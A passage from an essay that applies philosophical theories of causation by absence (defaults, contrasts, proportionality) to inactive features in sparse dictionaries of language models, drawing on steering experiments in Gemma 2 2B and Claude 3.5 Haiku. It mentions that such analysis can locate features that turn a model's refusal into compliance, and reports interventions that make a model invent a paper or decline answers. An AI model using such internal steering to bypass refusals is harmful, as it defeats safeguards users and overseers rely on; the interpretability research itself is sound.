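When ordinary text activates a basketball feature, it often activates features for players, teams and scores too, and training shaped the later layers on states in which these occur together. A researcher who switches on the basketball feature in the middle of a prompt about French cheese does so without the text that would normally activate it and the related features. The resulting state may be one that no prompt produces. In that case, the output shows how the network responds to a state that does not otherwise occur, and may do little to explain why it wrote what it did about cheese.

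This problem does not arise with the plant. It would have been strange for the Queen to water it, but the soil would have been wet in the ordinary way, and the plant would have responded as it does to any watering. Switching on a feature from outside is also strange, and it often puts the model in a strange state.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions move internal states away from those that occur naturally. Even replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it had this effect. They distinguish harmless shifts from pernicious ones. A shift is harmless if the later computation ignores it, as when the next layer's weights map it to zero. A pernicious shift activates a hidden pathway, a route through the network that ordinary inputs do not use. The output may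 then change exactly as the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to the network's normal operation.

According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers cannot identify pernicious shifts by measuring how far the altered state lies from natural ones, because harmless shifts increase that distance too.

This objection is compatible with premise 3. If switching on the basketball feature flips the token, then in this network the token would have been different had the feature been set to that activation. The objection challenges the use of that fact in an explanation, because if the token flips only through a hidden pathway, we learn little from the feature's inactivity about how the network arrived at its answer. This gives us reason to doubt premise 2, which lets any positive activation count as the alternative to inactivity.

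### Capping activations at natural values

An obvious reply is to allow only activations that the feature reaches on ordinary text. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, applied this limit to a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar names, such as obscure films and basketball players. Earlier researchers had found that steering with this feature makes the model decline to answer, and Che and Li confirmed this. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering at the published strength raised the share the model declined from 33% to 79%.

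They then took 400 new questions and changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the 95th percentile of its normal activations raised the share by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the value that the published steering reaches, which is higher than any activation they observed without intervention, raised the share by 12 points. The entities were unknown, so the feature may already have been active on some of these questions.

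Another of their tests is closer to switching on a silent feature. They paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the feature's value from the unknown case into the known one. The model declined to answer 28 percentage points more often for unknown entities, and copying the value reproduced only 12% of that difference, or about 3 points. The interval for this effect also included zero.

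Natural values have large effects in other cases. Che and Li set a direction associated with refusing harmful requests to its average value on prompts that the model refuses, and refusals rose by 29 points. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, copying the values of 147 features together reproduced about 95% of the difference between preferring a singular and a plural verb. The feature for unfamiliar names is only one case, but it is informative because researchers had singled it out for its strong effect under steering.

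Nobody appears to have measured what share of a language model's inactive features would change its output if switched on at activations they reach naturally. The figures of 40% for Gemma and 11% for CLIP come from pushing features much harder than that, and they count different kinds of change. The natural share is probably well below 40%, but it can't be reliably calculated from these results. Standard methods also leave out most of the relevant features. *Sparse feature circuits*, for instance, are sets of features that researchers select by comparing activations on two prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applied this method and scored between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example. It gave no score to features with the same activation on both prompts, including all those that were inactive on both.

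Removal experiments give a rough idea of how large the effect is. Liu and Deng removed features on the prompts that activate them most. For features that promote a coherent group of words, the logit of the most promoted word typically changed by between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For other features, the typical change was between 0.02 and 0.13. If adding a feature does about as much as removing it, most features would rarely change the predicted token at natural activations, and those that promote a coherent group of words would do so mainly when one of those words already had a logit close to the highest.

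Even a tiny share of features could be enough for premise 3, though. If one in 10,000 features in a dictionary of 30 million could flip the token at a natural activation, a single position would have about 3,000 absent causes. I would be surprised if the cap removed the problem, but this is extrapolation, not measurement.

A cap also leaves part of the objection unanswered, because a state can be unnatural even when every value in it is natural. Grant and colleagues give a geometrical example. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that such mixing can produce a point outside any natural region that isn't a box aligned with the coordinates. Similarly,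 the basketball feature may have an ordinary activation that never occurs alongside the features for cheese. Che and Li accept that their tests have this limitation.

It is also unclear which quantity to cap. Adding $a\,d_i$ to the state does not mean that the encoder, applied to the new state, will give feature $i$ an activation of $a$. In the toy dictionary, feature 3 started with a score of −1, and the first unit of its direction only brings that score up to zero:

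| Amount of feature 3 added | Resulting state | Activation computed from the new state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.4, 1.8) | 0 | Paris |
| 2 | (1.8, 2.6) | 1 | Rome |
| 3 | (1.2, 3.4) | 2 | Rome |

The output stays "Paris" if the amount added is capped at 1, but it can become "Rome" if the cap of 1 applies to the activation computed afterwards. This difference also matters in real models, where Che and Li had to add about 3.5 times the requested change in the score of the feature for unfamiliar names to give it the activation they wanted. Matching the activations more exactly is not always better. For the 147 verb features, a method that did so reproduced 80% of the natural difference, while simply adding the directions reproduced 95%.

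A cap also needs a range to refer to, and the range may cover all text or only prompts like the one in question.

Copying a whole internal state from another prompt avoids unnatural combinations within that state. Che and Li asked a model about the same entities by a common name and by a rare alias, and its answers were 11.2 points more accurate with the common name. Copying the entire state at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the value of a feature for familiar names lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Because the full copy changes many features at once, the recovered accuracy does not show which feature's absence had made the answers worse.

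## Answers that do without norms

Experiments support premise 3, so avoiding the conclusion of the profligacy argument requires rejecting premise 1 or restricting premise 2. The most familiar way to do this is to appeal to norms, on the grounds that the gardener had a duty to water the plant and the Queen did not. Many philosophers dislike this answer because they think causation should not depend on human expectations. Features are a further reason to seek a different answer, because no one has promised that any of them will activate.

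### Denying that absences are causes

Beebee rejects absences as causes because she thinks of causation as a network of events. Jones's failure to close a fire door is not an event, so it isn't part of the network that led to the fire. She still accepts absences in causal explanations, because we can explain an event by describing what its causal history lacked. "The fire happened because Jones didn't close the door" can therefore be true even though his failure caused nothing. In her view, ordinary speakers call some absences causes because they don't distinguish causation from causal explanation. The legal philosopher Michael Moore also holds that absences are never causes.

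Phil Dowe gives absences a secondary status, which he calls quasi-causation. Botterill and Lavelle, in *The Absent Relata Problem*, quote his definition, on which the non-occurrence of A quasi-caused B if some other event x caused B, and A would have prevented B by interacting with x. For example, a father's failure to grab his child quasi-causes an accident if grabbing the child would have prevented it. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) lists Dowe's view among several positions that a normality ordering can represent.

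For a dictionary, denying that omissions are causes means listing only active features as causes, as attribution graphs already do. Dowe's version adds a second list, of quasi-causes. The active features that put "Paris" ahead are his x, and every inactive feature that could have put "Rome" ahead is a quasi-cause. This leaves exactly as many quasi-causes as there were inactive features counted as causes before. Botterill and Lavelle make the same objection to Dowe's theory in general, because it makes everyone who could have prevented a death a quasi-cause of it.

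The standard objection to denying that absences can be causes is the case of beheading. An axe kills by cutting off the brain's blood supply, so the death comes about through an absence of oxygenated blood. If absences cause nothing, the causal chain from the axe to the death has a gap, and beheading, one of the clearest cases of causation, does not count as causing death.

The same structure can occur between features. Suppose that feature A is active at 3 and lowers the score of feature B, which would otherwise be active at 2. Each unit of B reduces the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", and A has no direct effect on either word:

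$$\text{score}_B=2-z_A,\qquad \text{lead of "Paris"}=2-1.4\,z_B$$

| Intervention | Activation of B | Lead of "Paris" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | Paris |
| A off | 2 | −0.8 | Rome |
| A off, B held at 0 | 0 | 2 | Paris |

Switching A off changes the output only if B is allowed to change too. Because B is at zero, it contributes nothing, so a graph of actual contributions has no path from A to the output. A researcher who follows only the paths in this graph will miss both B and A, even though A is active. Dowe would have to say that A is only a quasi-cause of "Paris". Switching A off would show that A matters, but describing how it works requires mentioning B.

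Beebee can reply that B belongs in the explanation but is not a cause. This is consistent, but interpretability researchers are trying to write explanations. If B can appear in one, so can every other inactive feature with a large enough effect, and researchers still have to choose among them. Beebee thinks common sense picks out the absences that are salient in an explanation. Readers have a sense of what is salient in cases about plants and fire doors, but few people have one for the contents of a sparse dictionary.

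### Accepting every absence

Clarke argues in *Absence Causation for Causal Dispositionalists* that if we deny that absences can be causes, we must reject too many causal claims. People die in famines from lack of food, and food runs short for lack of rain. Scientists talk this way as readily as everyone else. If a theory makes all such statements false, we may doubt that it is a theory of causation.

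To allow for absences, Clarke adapts an idea Lewis considered in *Void and Object* (2004). Lewis used the word "biff" for whatever relation connects ordinary causes to their effects, such as the exertion of a force. An absence cannot biff anything, but an absence of events of kind C can cause an event e in a derivative sense if an event of kind C would or might have biffed something incompatible with e. Lewis rejected this as a full analysis of causation because a different relation might connect causes to effects in other possible worlds. Clarke keeps the distinction between basic and derivative causation but replaces biff with the exercise of powers, such as the power of food to nourish.

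This distinction applies well to features. An active feature's contribution, $z_iw_i$ in the simple model, corresponds to basic causation, and an inactive feature's effect if activated, $v\,w_i$, corresponds to derivative causation. We can then explain why active and inactive features seem so different while counting both as causes. But the distinction does not separate one inactive feature from another.

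Clarke adds that absences have the usual marks of causes: they explain their effects, help us predict them, and give us a way to alter them. Inactive features have these marks to different degrees. Switching one on can alter the output. But if a feature is active on one input in 100,000, learning that it is inactive changes the probability of any output by at most 1 in 100,000, so its inactivity is almost useless for prediction.

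Lewis explains why we leave most absences unmentioned, but one objection is that people deny outright that these absences are causes. Clarke answers that people often mistake an inappropriate remark for a false one. "The Queen's failure to donate caused famine deaths" sounds false because it is an odd thing to say when nobody expected her to donate. He finds this mistake more plausible than the one Beebee attributes to ordinary speakers, but he leaves open whether a theory that counts only some absences as causes would be better still. The objection is weaker for features in any case, because people have no everyday judgements about features that a theory could contradict.

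A true list of thousands of absent causes would be useful to people who want to know what would have changed the output. An engineer could search it for features to steer with, and a safety auditor could look for features that would turn a refusal into compliance. A reader who wants to know why the model wrote "Paris" would learn much less from it, since in the simple model quite different prompts could give the same list.

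Lewis would shorten the list by mentioning only the relevant absences. In conversation, the question and the shared background usually make clear which absences are relevant. A program that draws attribution graphs has no such cues, so someone has to give it a rule. Lewis's remarks suggest leaving out what the reader already knows and whatever would give a false hint. For example, mentioning an inactive feature for programming errors in an explanation of a sentence about French cheese would hint that there had been some reason to expect that feature to be active. To avoid false hints, a researcher must know which features there was reason to expect. Philosophers who count only some absences as causes often use the same distinction, but they use it to decide which absences are causes rather than which to mention.

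### Treating zero as a state like any other

Both of these answers assume that an activation of zero is an absence. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, deny that this matters. They developed their theory for systems such as neural networks and circuits of logic gates, where a unit's states carry labels such as 0 and 1. They argue that causation by omission raises no special problem, because the labels have no meaning of their own.

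The method treats every combination of input states as equally likely, then measures how much the outcome raises the probability of the inputs' actual states. The cause is the set of inputs with the greatest rise, or a smaller set within it if that does equally well. A further condition applies to outcomes that involve several units. Take a gate that switches on when at least three of its four inputs are on, and suppose that A, B and C are on and D is off. Before we know the outcome, the probability that A, B and C are all on is 1/8. Given that the gate is on, it is 2/5. The probability that D is off falls from 1/2 to 1/5, so D's state is not part of the cause. When the gate is off, the inputs that are off cause the outcome.

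Suppose that any one of 13 inactive features would have replaced "Paris" with "Rome", and that each is either on or off while everything else stays fixed. "Paris" appears only if all 13 are off, which has a prior probability of 1/8,192. Given "Paris", the probability that all 13 are off is 1. The method therefore gives a single cause made up of all 13 zeros. With 660 such features, the single cause would have 660 parts, so the explanation is no shorter even though Albantakis and colleagues allow each outcome only one cause. The method also assigns each of the 13 zeros an individual effect of the same strength, 1 bit, however close the feature came to activating.

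The claim about labels is partly right for dictionaries. Let $M$ be the largest activation of feature $j$. We can describe the feature by $M-z_j$ instead of $z_j$, reverse its direction, and adjust the constant:

$$c+\sum_i z_i d_i=(c+M d_j)+(M-z_j)(-d_j)+\sum_{i\ne j}z_i d_i$$

Both sides give the same state on every input, but on the right the feature has the value $M$ whenever it is inactive on the left. Nothing in the sum makes the first description better than the second. The difference comes from training, because a penalty on activity would be very large for the second description if the feature had the value $M$ on almost every input. Zero therefore has a special role in the objective that produced the dictionary, even though we can relabel it without changing what the dictionary computes.

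Equal weighting fits a sparse dictionary less well. If every feature is as likely to be on as off, a dictionary of 10,000 features will typically have about 5,000 active, whereas ordinary text might activate 100. Most of the counterfactual states that the method averages over would be very different from any the network encounters. Albantakis and colleagues weight states equally because they think the causes of an outcome should not depend on how common an input is elsewhere. That is reasonable for a logic gate, which has a specified output for every input. But the network's later layers were trained on the states that text produces, so their response to 5,000 active features may reveal little about how they normally work.

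### Absences that depend on something present

*Holes, Absence Causation and the Problem of Profligacy* gives a more selective answer, counting an absence as a cause only if it depends on some material object. A hole in the heart depends on the heart, and only heart tissue can remove it, since a Gore-Tex patch fills the hole without removing it. So the missing heart tissue, but not the missing Gore-Tex, causes the patient's lack of oxygen. For holes, missing material counts as a cause only if it is the kind that the surrounding object is made of.

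The paper's second criterion, for what it calls surface absences, is that such an absence can be a cause only if the kind of thing that is absent was once present at that surface. Suppose a Gore-Tex patch inflames the heart wall and a surgeon removes the patch. The inflammation then subsides because the Gore-Tex is gone. Pericardium would also have caused inflammation, but its absence is not a cause, because there was never any pericardium there.

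The criterion for holes is little help with features. All the features in a layer's dictionary are directions in the same vector space, so in the relevant sense they are made of the same material as the state that lacks them. The criterion for surface absences works better. Consider the prompt "The capital of Italy is Rome. The capital of France is". Features that promote "Rome" may be active in the first sentence and inactive at the last token. Their earlier activity makes their later inactivity eligible as a cause, while the inactivity of a feature for programming errors that was never active is ineligible. If each position has 300 active features, the first nine positions of a ten-token prompt have at most 2,700 distinct active features. In a dictionary of 30 million, the criterion therefore excludes more than 99.99% of the features without appealing to norms.

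An earlier token is a different location from the present one. A stricter reading would require the feature's direction to have been present at the same token position in an earlier layer, before a later layer removed it. Applying it would require researchers to match features across layers. The looser reading, which accepts activity at an earlier token, becomes less selective as the prompt grows, since 100,000 tokens produce up to 30 million positive activations, though many of these would be repeats.

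Both readings can also exclude features that matter. In the example of A and B, A affects the output only by keeping B inactive, but B may never have been active because A suppressed it from the start. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be excluded for the same reason on a prompt that names a famous person throughout.

The paper's author doubts that the approach extends to omissions such as Flora's failure to water her plants. It might work if Flora and her plants formed a system that excluded the Dalai Lama. That would not help with features, because they all describe parts of one network.

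### Functional states and the right level of detail

In *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences*, Tiehen also ties absences to what is present. He holds that an absence consists in having some positive property or other that plays a certain causal role. The gardener may fail to water the plant by napping or by watching the news, and the plant dies either way. Similarly, the state $(3,1)$ is one way for feature 3 of the toy dictionary to be inactive, and so is every other state $(x_1,x_2)$ for which $0.8x_2\le 0.6x_1$. A feature's inactivity therefore need not be mysterious, because the network is always in some positive state.

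The theory also rules out one kind of spurious cause. In a case based on one of Sartorio's, a man eats a plate of stale biscuits and gets a stomach ache. Had he been on a spaceship to the moon, he would not have eaten them, so the ache depends on his absence from the spaceship. Tiehen applies Stephen Yablo's requirement of *proportionality*, that a cause should have neither too much detail nor too little. If the man had stayed off the spaceship but eaten no biscuits, he would have had no ache. The cause is therefore his eating the biscuits, not his absence from the spaceship.

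TopK dictionaries produce cases like this. With $k=1$, feature 2 of the toy dictionary is inactive because feature 1 took the only place. If feature 2 had been active instead of feature 1, the output would have been "Rome", so "Paris" depends on feature 2's inactivity. But if feature 3 had taken the place and feature 2 had stayed inactive, the output would also have been "Rome". By Tiehen's test, the cause is feature 1's activity, not feature 2's inactivity.

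Tiehen concedes in a footnote that the test does not exclude the Queen. Whatever she was doing instead of watering the plant, such as hosting a gala, did not kill it, so there is no positive event to replace her omission. In ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries, most inactive features are like the Queen's omission, because switching one on need not displace any other feature. The theory also has trouble with differences that researchers care about. The paper on holes objects that a patched heart and a healthy heart keep the blood apart equally well, so a theory based on causal roles cannot say that only the patched heart still has a hole. Similarly, the theory has trouble distinguishing a suppressed feature from one that nothing excited, because both contribute nothing.

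Dowe has also tried to use proportionality to rule out the Queen's failure to water the plant as a cause. He asks which property of the plant has the right amount of detail. "Not watered by the gardener" has too much, since the plant would have lived if someone else had watered it. "Not given any substance" has too little, since apple juice would not have saved it. He settles on "not given any water", which has the surprising result that the gardener's failure is no more a cause than the Queen's.

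Applied to features, his test favours groups over their members. Each of the ten inactive features could have put "during" ahead. Even with the first held inactive, the second could have changed the output, so the inactivity of all ten is a better candidate than the inactivity of the first. This is a reason to group split features. But unrelated features could also have changed the output, so the test leads beyond these ten to "nothing put another word ahead", which is true of every output and identifies no feature.

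Bernstein similarly objects that Dowe chooses between descriptions with different amounts of detail, whereas the original problem was to choose between the gardener's failure and the Queen's, which have the same amount. She also argues that absences lack the hierarchy that proportionality needs. Two aqua objects resemble each other in colour, but two things that are not aqua, such as a red car and the number 17, may have nothing in common. This second criticism only partly applies to features, because researchers can compare what inactive features would do if they were active. They can use that comparison to group absences, but not to decide which groups to cite.

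### Choosing a contrast

Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, explain absences through contrasts. When we ask why something happened, we usually want to know why it happened rather than some particular alternative. A good answer cites a difference between the histories of the two outcomes. Botterill and Lavelle give the example of a man whose house wastes energy because he left an appliance on. Strangers also failed to turn it off, but the alternative he has in mind is not one in which strangers do so, and the explanation should therefore cite only his own omission.

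Schaffer also uses contrasts, but he builds them into causation itself. On his view, an absence gets its causal force from a connection that would have existed. If the gardener had watered the flowers, the water would have made them bloom. Botterill and Lavelle think this puts the causal process in the wrong place. Their example is Albert Alexander, a policeman treated with penicillin for an infection in 1941. He began to recover, but the supply ran out and he died. The lack of penicillin caused his death, yet the process that killed him was the multiplication of bacteria, and anything that stopped the bacteria would have saved him. In their view, when we cite an absence we refer to a whole situation, and the positive features of that situation cause the effect.

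An explanation that cites an inactive feature should also mention the active ones. In the toy dictionary, feature 3's inactivity explains "Paris" only together with feature 1's activity, which put "Paris" ahead. Without feature 1, the output would have been "Rome" whether or not feature 3 was active.

Contrasts can do more if the alternative is an actual run of the network. To explain why a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" rather than "Rome", a researcher can run it on "The capital of Italy is" and look for features that are active there but inactive on the French prompt. If 300 features are active per position, the last token has at most 300 candidates. The second prompt also supplies the activation value to test, which the bare counterfactual does not specify. Some candidates will fail the test, since copying one feature's value from another prompt may change very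 little, as Che and Li found. A feature such as B can pass, provided A is inactive on the second prompt.

Of the answers that avoid norms, this one gives the most usable selection, but the selection depends on which prompt is used as the contrast. "The capital of Italy is" seems a natural choice because it differs from the prompt about France by one word and poses the same kind of question. Code that prints the name of Italy's capital may also lead the model to write "Rome", and using it as the contrast would make programming features candidates. Botterill and Lavelle require the two situations to be closely similar and leave the rest to context. If any prompt that yields "Rome" could serve as the contrast, the candidates would include every feature that is active on at least one such prompt and inactive on the prompt about France. To keep the list short, a researcher needs a reason to prefer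 some contrasts to others.

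## Default values, and whether zero is the default for a feature

A variable's default value is the value it takes when nothing special happens. If a variable has one, we have a reason to compare what actually happened with that value and set the other alternatives aside.

### Defaults and departures

In *Prevention, Preemption, Sufficient Reason*, Hitchcock (2007) defines the default value of a variable as the one we would expect if we knew nothing about intervening causes, and calls any other value deviant. Some defaults are states that persist until something disturbs them. In Newtonian physics, for example, a moving body's default velocity is the velocity it had a moment earlier. For human actions, Hitchcock's rule of thumb is that staying still is the default and doing anything that requires movement is deviant.

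Peter Menzies, who raised the problem of profligate causes, has a similar view. According to *Graded Causation and Defaults*, his 2004 and 2007 papers take the default to be the way a system develops if nothing disturbs it, and he lets this affect which counterfactuals are true. Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, argues that the equations of a causal model are not enough, because they don't distinguish default states from departures. He tests for dependence in a simplified version of the situation, in which some of the variables that had departed from their defaults have returned to them.

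All three accounts favour citing a variable as a cause when it departs from its default and treating it as background when it doesn't. This rule alone doesn't settle the plant case. By Hitchcock's rule of thumb, the gardener and the Queen are both at their defaults, since neither moved. To distinguish them, we have to treat watering as the gardener's default because he promised to do it.

Hitchcock adds the principle that a variable takes its default value when all its causes take theirs. Suppose an assassin poisons someone's coffee, and a bodyguard who has the antidote does not use it. The death depends on both the poisoning and the bodyguard's omission. The poisoning is a complete explanation of the death, because without it everything would have stayed at its default. The omission is an incomplete one, because it is itself a default and cannot lead to a death unless something else has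 departed from its own default. Hitchcock thinks this is why the omission seems different from the poisoning, whether or not we count it as a cause.

### Could a better model replace defaults?

Blanchard and Schaffer argue in *Cause without Default* (2017) that choosing an apt causal model solves the problems that others use defaults to solve. They point out that a causal model is a representation, so we can always ask whether it is faithful to the situation (quoted in McDonald, *Causal Models and Metaphysics*). An example that seems to require defaults may just be badly modelled.

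In a standard example, an assassin decides not to poison the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. In the simplest model, the victim survives if there is no poison or if there is antidote. This equation has the same form as one in which a forest burns if lightning strikes or if an arsonist drops a match. When both happen, both seem to be causes of the fire, so a theory based only on the equations has to count the antidote as a cause too. Defaults distinguish the two cases. The antidote makes a difference only if someone has poisoned the coffee, which is a departure from the default, whereas the match makes a difference if there is no lightning, which is the default.

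A fuller model also separates them. Let $N$ be 1 if the antidote neutralises some poison and 0 otherwise, and let the victim survive if there is no poison or if $N$ is 1. The antidote can save the victim only through $N$, which was 0 because there was nothing to neutralise. If we imagine poison in the coffee and hold $N$ at 0, the victim dies with or without the antidote. The antidote therefore did not contribute to the victim's survival, and we can show this without mentioning defaults.

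This remedy does not help with the plant, because a more detailed model would give the Queen's omission the same extra steps as the gardener's. Someone who rejects defaults can instead require a variable's values to represent only possibilities worth taking seriously. The Queen watering the plant is not one of them, so an apt model would leave it out. Defenders of defaults can reply that we decide which possibilities are serious by asking what is normal or expected, which reintroduces defaults under another name. Hitchcock concedes that choosing an appropriate model is more an art than a science. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* makes the list of default and deviant values one of five components of a causal model, so choosing the defaults is part of choosing the model.

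Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, argues that adding defaults makes a theory unclear and leads it to predict conflicting intuitions where our judgements are firm. He also sees a problem with letting the choice of variables determine what caused what. If two people's rocks hit a window at the same moment, one person's throw cannot count as a cause in a model that has no variable for it. He concludes that causal models are useful for representing causal structure but cannot provide a complete theory of particular causes.

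Training has already fixed the variables in a dictionary, and the researcher mainly has to choose which activations to treat as possible for each feature. We might say that zero is the default for a programming feature on a prompt about cheese, or that its positive activations are not serious possibilities there. We need the same information about the network to defend either claim, so Blanchard and Schaffer's criticism mainly changes where in the analysis we make the judgement, rather than its content.

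### What could make zero the default?

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, treats zero as the default for dictionary features. Researchers often test a unit by setting it to zero, but he notes in a footnote that they do not generally consider this principled unless the unit's default value is zero, as with sparse autoencoders. An ordinary neuron may hover around another value, which would make zero an unusual state for it. The footnote does not explain what makes zero the default for a dictionary feature.

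The most obvious reason to treat zero as a feature's default is that the dictionary was trained with a sparsity penalty. Every positive activation adds to the penalty, so a feature tends to stay at zero unless activating it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh that addition. A positive activation therefore needs a reason, much as Hitchcock's deviant values do. But training averages the penalty over a large body of text, so a feature can usually be active in a rare kind of text and still add little to the penalty. If its activation is 5 throughout a kind of text that makes up one token in 10,000, that text adds only 0.0005 to its average activation. The penalty also shaped only the dictionary, since the language model had finished training before the dictionary existed. The argument from the penalty doesn't apply to TopK dictionaries, which produce zeros without one.

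Frequency gives a more direct argument that zero is the default. When only one feature in 100,000 is active at each position, we should expect the average feature to be zero, so zero comes close to meeting Hitchcock's definition of a default. But what we should expect depends on what we know. A feature for English prose is more likely to be inactive if we know only that the input is text than if we know it is a page of a novel in English.

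The last candidate for a feature's default is its state without any input. If we put $x=0$ into the encoder formula, the feature's score is its constant $b_i$. A ReLU feature is then active if $b_i$ is positive and inactive if it is negative, so the default can differ between features. It is also unclear why $x=0$ should matter, because a language model needs at least one token to run and may never produce that state.

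A feature also does not stay at zero by inertia, as a body keeps its velocity, because the network computes its state afresh at every token position. However, Anthropic researchers found that the same feature is often active at many neighbouring positions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so we could take the previous position's activation as the default for the next one. This default would again be zero for most features, but not for a feature that had been active throughout the preceding sentence.

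These considerations support zero as the default for most features on most inputs. None of them supports it for every feature on every input.

### Zero, mean and resampled baselines

In an experiment, choosing a default means choosing a baseline, the value a researcher substitutes for the actual one. Mueller describes two common baselines besides zero. One is the unit's mean activation over a sample of general text. The other is its activation on a different input, which may be an unrelated text or a minimally different one, such as "The managers" in place of "The manager".

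Zero and the general mean are almost the same for a single sparse feature, but the two can give different default states for the whole network. A feature that is active at 10 once in 100,000 positions has a mean of 0.0001. In a dictionary of 30 million such features, the means add up to 3,000, which is as much total activation as 300 features at 10. Setting every feature to zero reduces the reconstructed state to the constant $c$, while setting every feature to its mean gives the average of all the reconstructions.

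The baselines disagree even about a single feature if it is active much more often in one kind of text than in others. Suppose that a user asks an AI assistant a question and that the model's answer leads an apology by 2. A certain feature is inactive here, and each unit of it would move the gap by 0.6 towards the apology. The feature is always at either 0 or 5. It is active at 0.1% of positions in general text and on 80% of questions put to the assistant. These numbers are invented:

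| Baseline | Value put in | Lead of the answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | Answer |
| Mean over general text | 0.005 | 1.997 | Answer |
| Mean over questions to the assistant | 4 | −0.4 | Apology |
| Resampled from general text | 0 or 5 | 2 or −1 | Apology in 0.1% of trials |
| Resampled from questions to the assistant | 0 or 5 | 2 or −1 | Apology in 80% of trials |

If the baseline is zero, the feature's inactivity can never make a difference, because the experiment replaces zero with zero. Inactivity usually does make a difference when the baseline comes from other questions. The mean and the resampled baseline can also give different results. If the feature were active on half of the questions, its mean would be 2.5, a value it never takes. With the mean as the baseline, the answer would still lead by 0.5, but resampling would produce an apology in half of the trials.

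For active features, using zero as the baseline can produce too many causes. Suppose a feature for English prose has an activation of 5 on a prompt, adds 0.5 per unit to the score of the actual output token, and has a mean activation of 4.8 over English prose. If the token leads by 2, setting the feature to zero removes 2.5 and changes the output, whereas setting it to the mean removes only 0.1 and leaves the output the same. The feature therefore counts as a cause under the zero baseline but as a background condition under the mean baseline.

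### If zero is always the default

If zero is the default for every feature, the rule about departures excludes every inactive feature, and the profligacy problem disappears. The drawback is serious because, as *Graded Causation and Defaults* points out, anyone who always treats inaction as more normal than action has to give up causation by omission.

The same paper discusses an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath. Whether we call this an action or an absence of breathing, it departs from the default, because people breathe unless something stops them. If some features are likewise active unless something suppresses them, zero is not their default, and the rule should let us cite their inactivity as a cause.

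### "Can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic researchers described features of this kind in a 2025 companion to the study by Ameisen and colleagues. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name, in one word, the sport Michael Batkin plays. No well-known athlete has that name, and the model's response was an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him. At the first token of the apology, sport-related features promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. These features are active when the assistant's response questions the premise of a request or reports a lack of the information needed to answer.

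Two groups of features activated the "can't answer" features. The first group is active on almost any prompt formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, so the researchers inferred that the "can't answer" features are on by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. The second group consists of features for unfamiliar names. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activated this group, so names also seem to count as unfamiliar by default.

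When the researchers asked the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. Some of the "can't answer" features were inactive on this prompt, and the others were less active than on the Batkin prompt. To see the suppression, the researchers had to trace back from the "can't answer" features instead of from the answer.

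They then intervened on the circuit and also used two prompts that asked for a paper by a named researcher. When asked about Josh Batson, who is less well known, the model replied that it could not confidently name one. When asked about the more famous Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known paper that he did not write.

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Raise known-answer and known-entity features | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
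| Michael Jordan's sport | Inhibit known-answer features | The model sometimes responds with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate features for unfamiliar names | Apparently not enough to make the model decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Raise known-answer features | The model invents an answer, with a stronger effect at higher activations |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit known-answer and known-entity features | "Can't answer" features become more active, and the model eventually declines |

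The Karpathy result is the best evidence for a default other than zero. Several known-answer and known-entity features were weakly active on that prompt, presumably because his name is familiar. When the researchers inhibited them, the "can't answer" features became more active, though no one had directly added activation to them. A default should return like this when whatever overrides it is removed.

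The researchers needed interventions that were quite strong relative to the features' activations on the original prompts, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their failure to make the model decline the Jordan question also fits Che and Li's result for Gemma 2 2B, where setting a feature for unfamiliar names to natural values had little effect. However, Ferrando and colleagues' *Do I Know This Entity?* reports directions in another model that can make it refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. These directions came from autoencoders trained on the base model but also affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

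If zero were the default for every feature, an explanation of "Basketball" could cite the known-answer features, because they are active, but not the "can't answer" features that had fallen to zero. If the circuit works roughly as the Anthropic researchers describe, that would leave out part of what the known-answer features did. The features that were still weakly active on the Jordan prompt were probably less active than usual for such questions, so a departure from default can be a matter of degree.

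### A default for a feature in a context

Hitchcock allows the same state to be a default in one case and deviant in another. Being alive is normally the default for a person, but in the story of Jesus raising Lazarus from the dead, the default is that Lazarus stays dead. Likewise, an activation of zero can be the default for a feature in some cases and deviant in others.

The earlier example of features A and B needs only one addition to show this. Let B be a "can't answer" feature and A a known-answer feature, and let H be a feature that is active at 1 whenever a user asks the assistant a question:

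$$\text{score}_B=2z_H-z_A$$

| Input | H | A | Score of B | Activation of B | Default of B, given H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in a novel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question about an unknown person | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Question about a famous person | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

B is inactive on the first and third inputs, but only on the third is its inactivity a departure from default. This gives a way to define the default. Let $K$ be the set of features that the context activates, whatever else the prompt contains. The default of feature $i$ is the activation it would have if it received input only from the features in $K$, at their actual activations:

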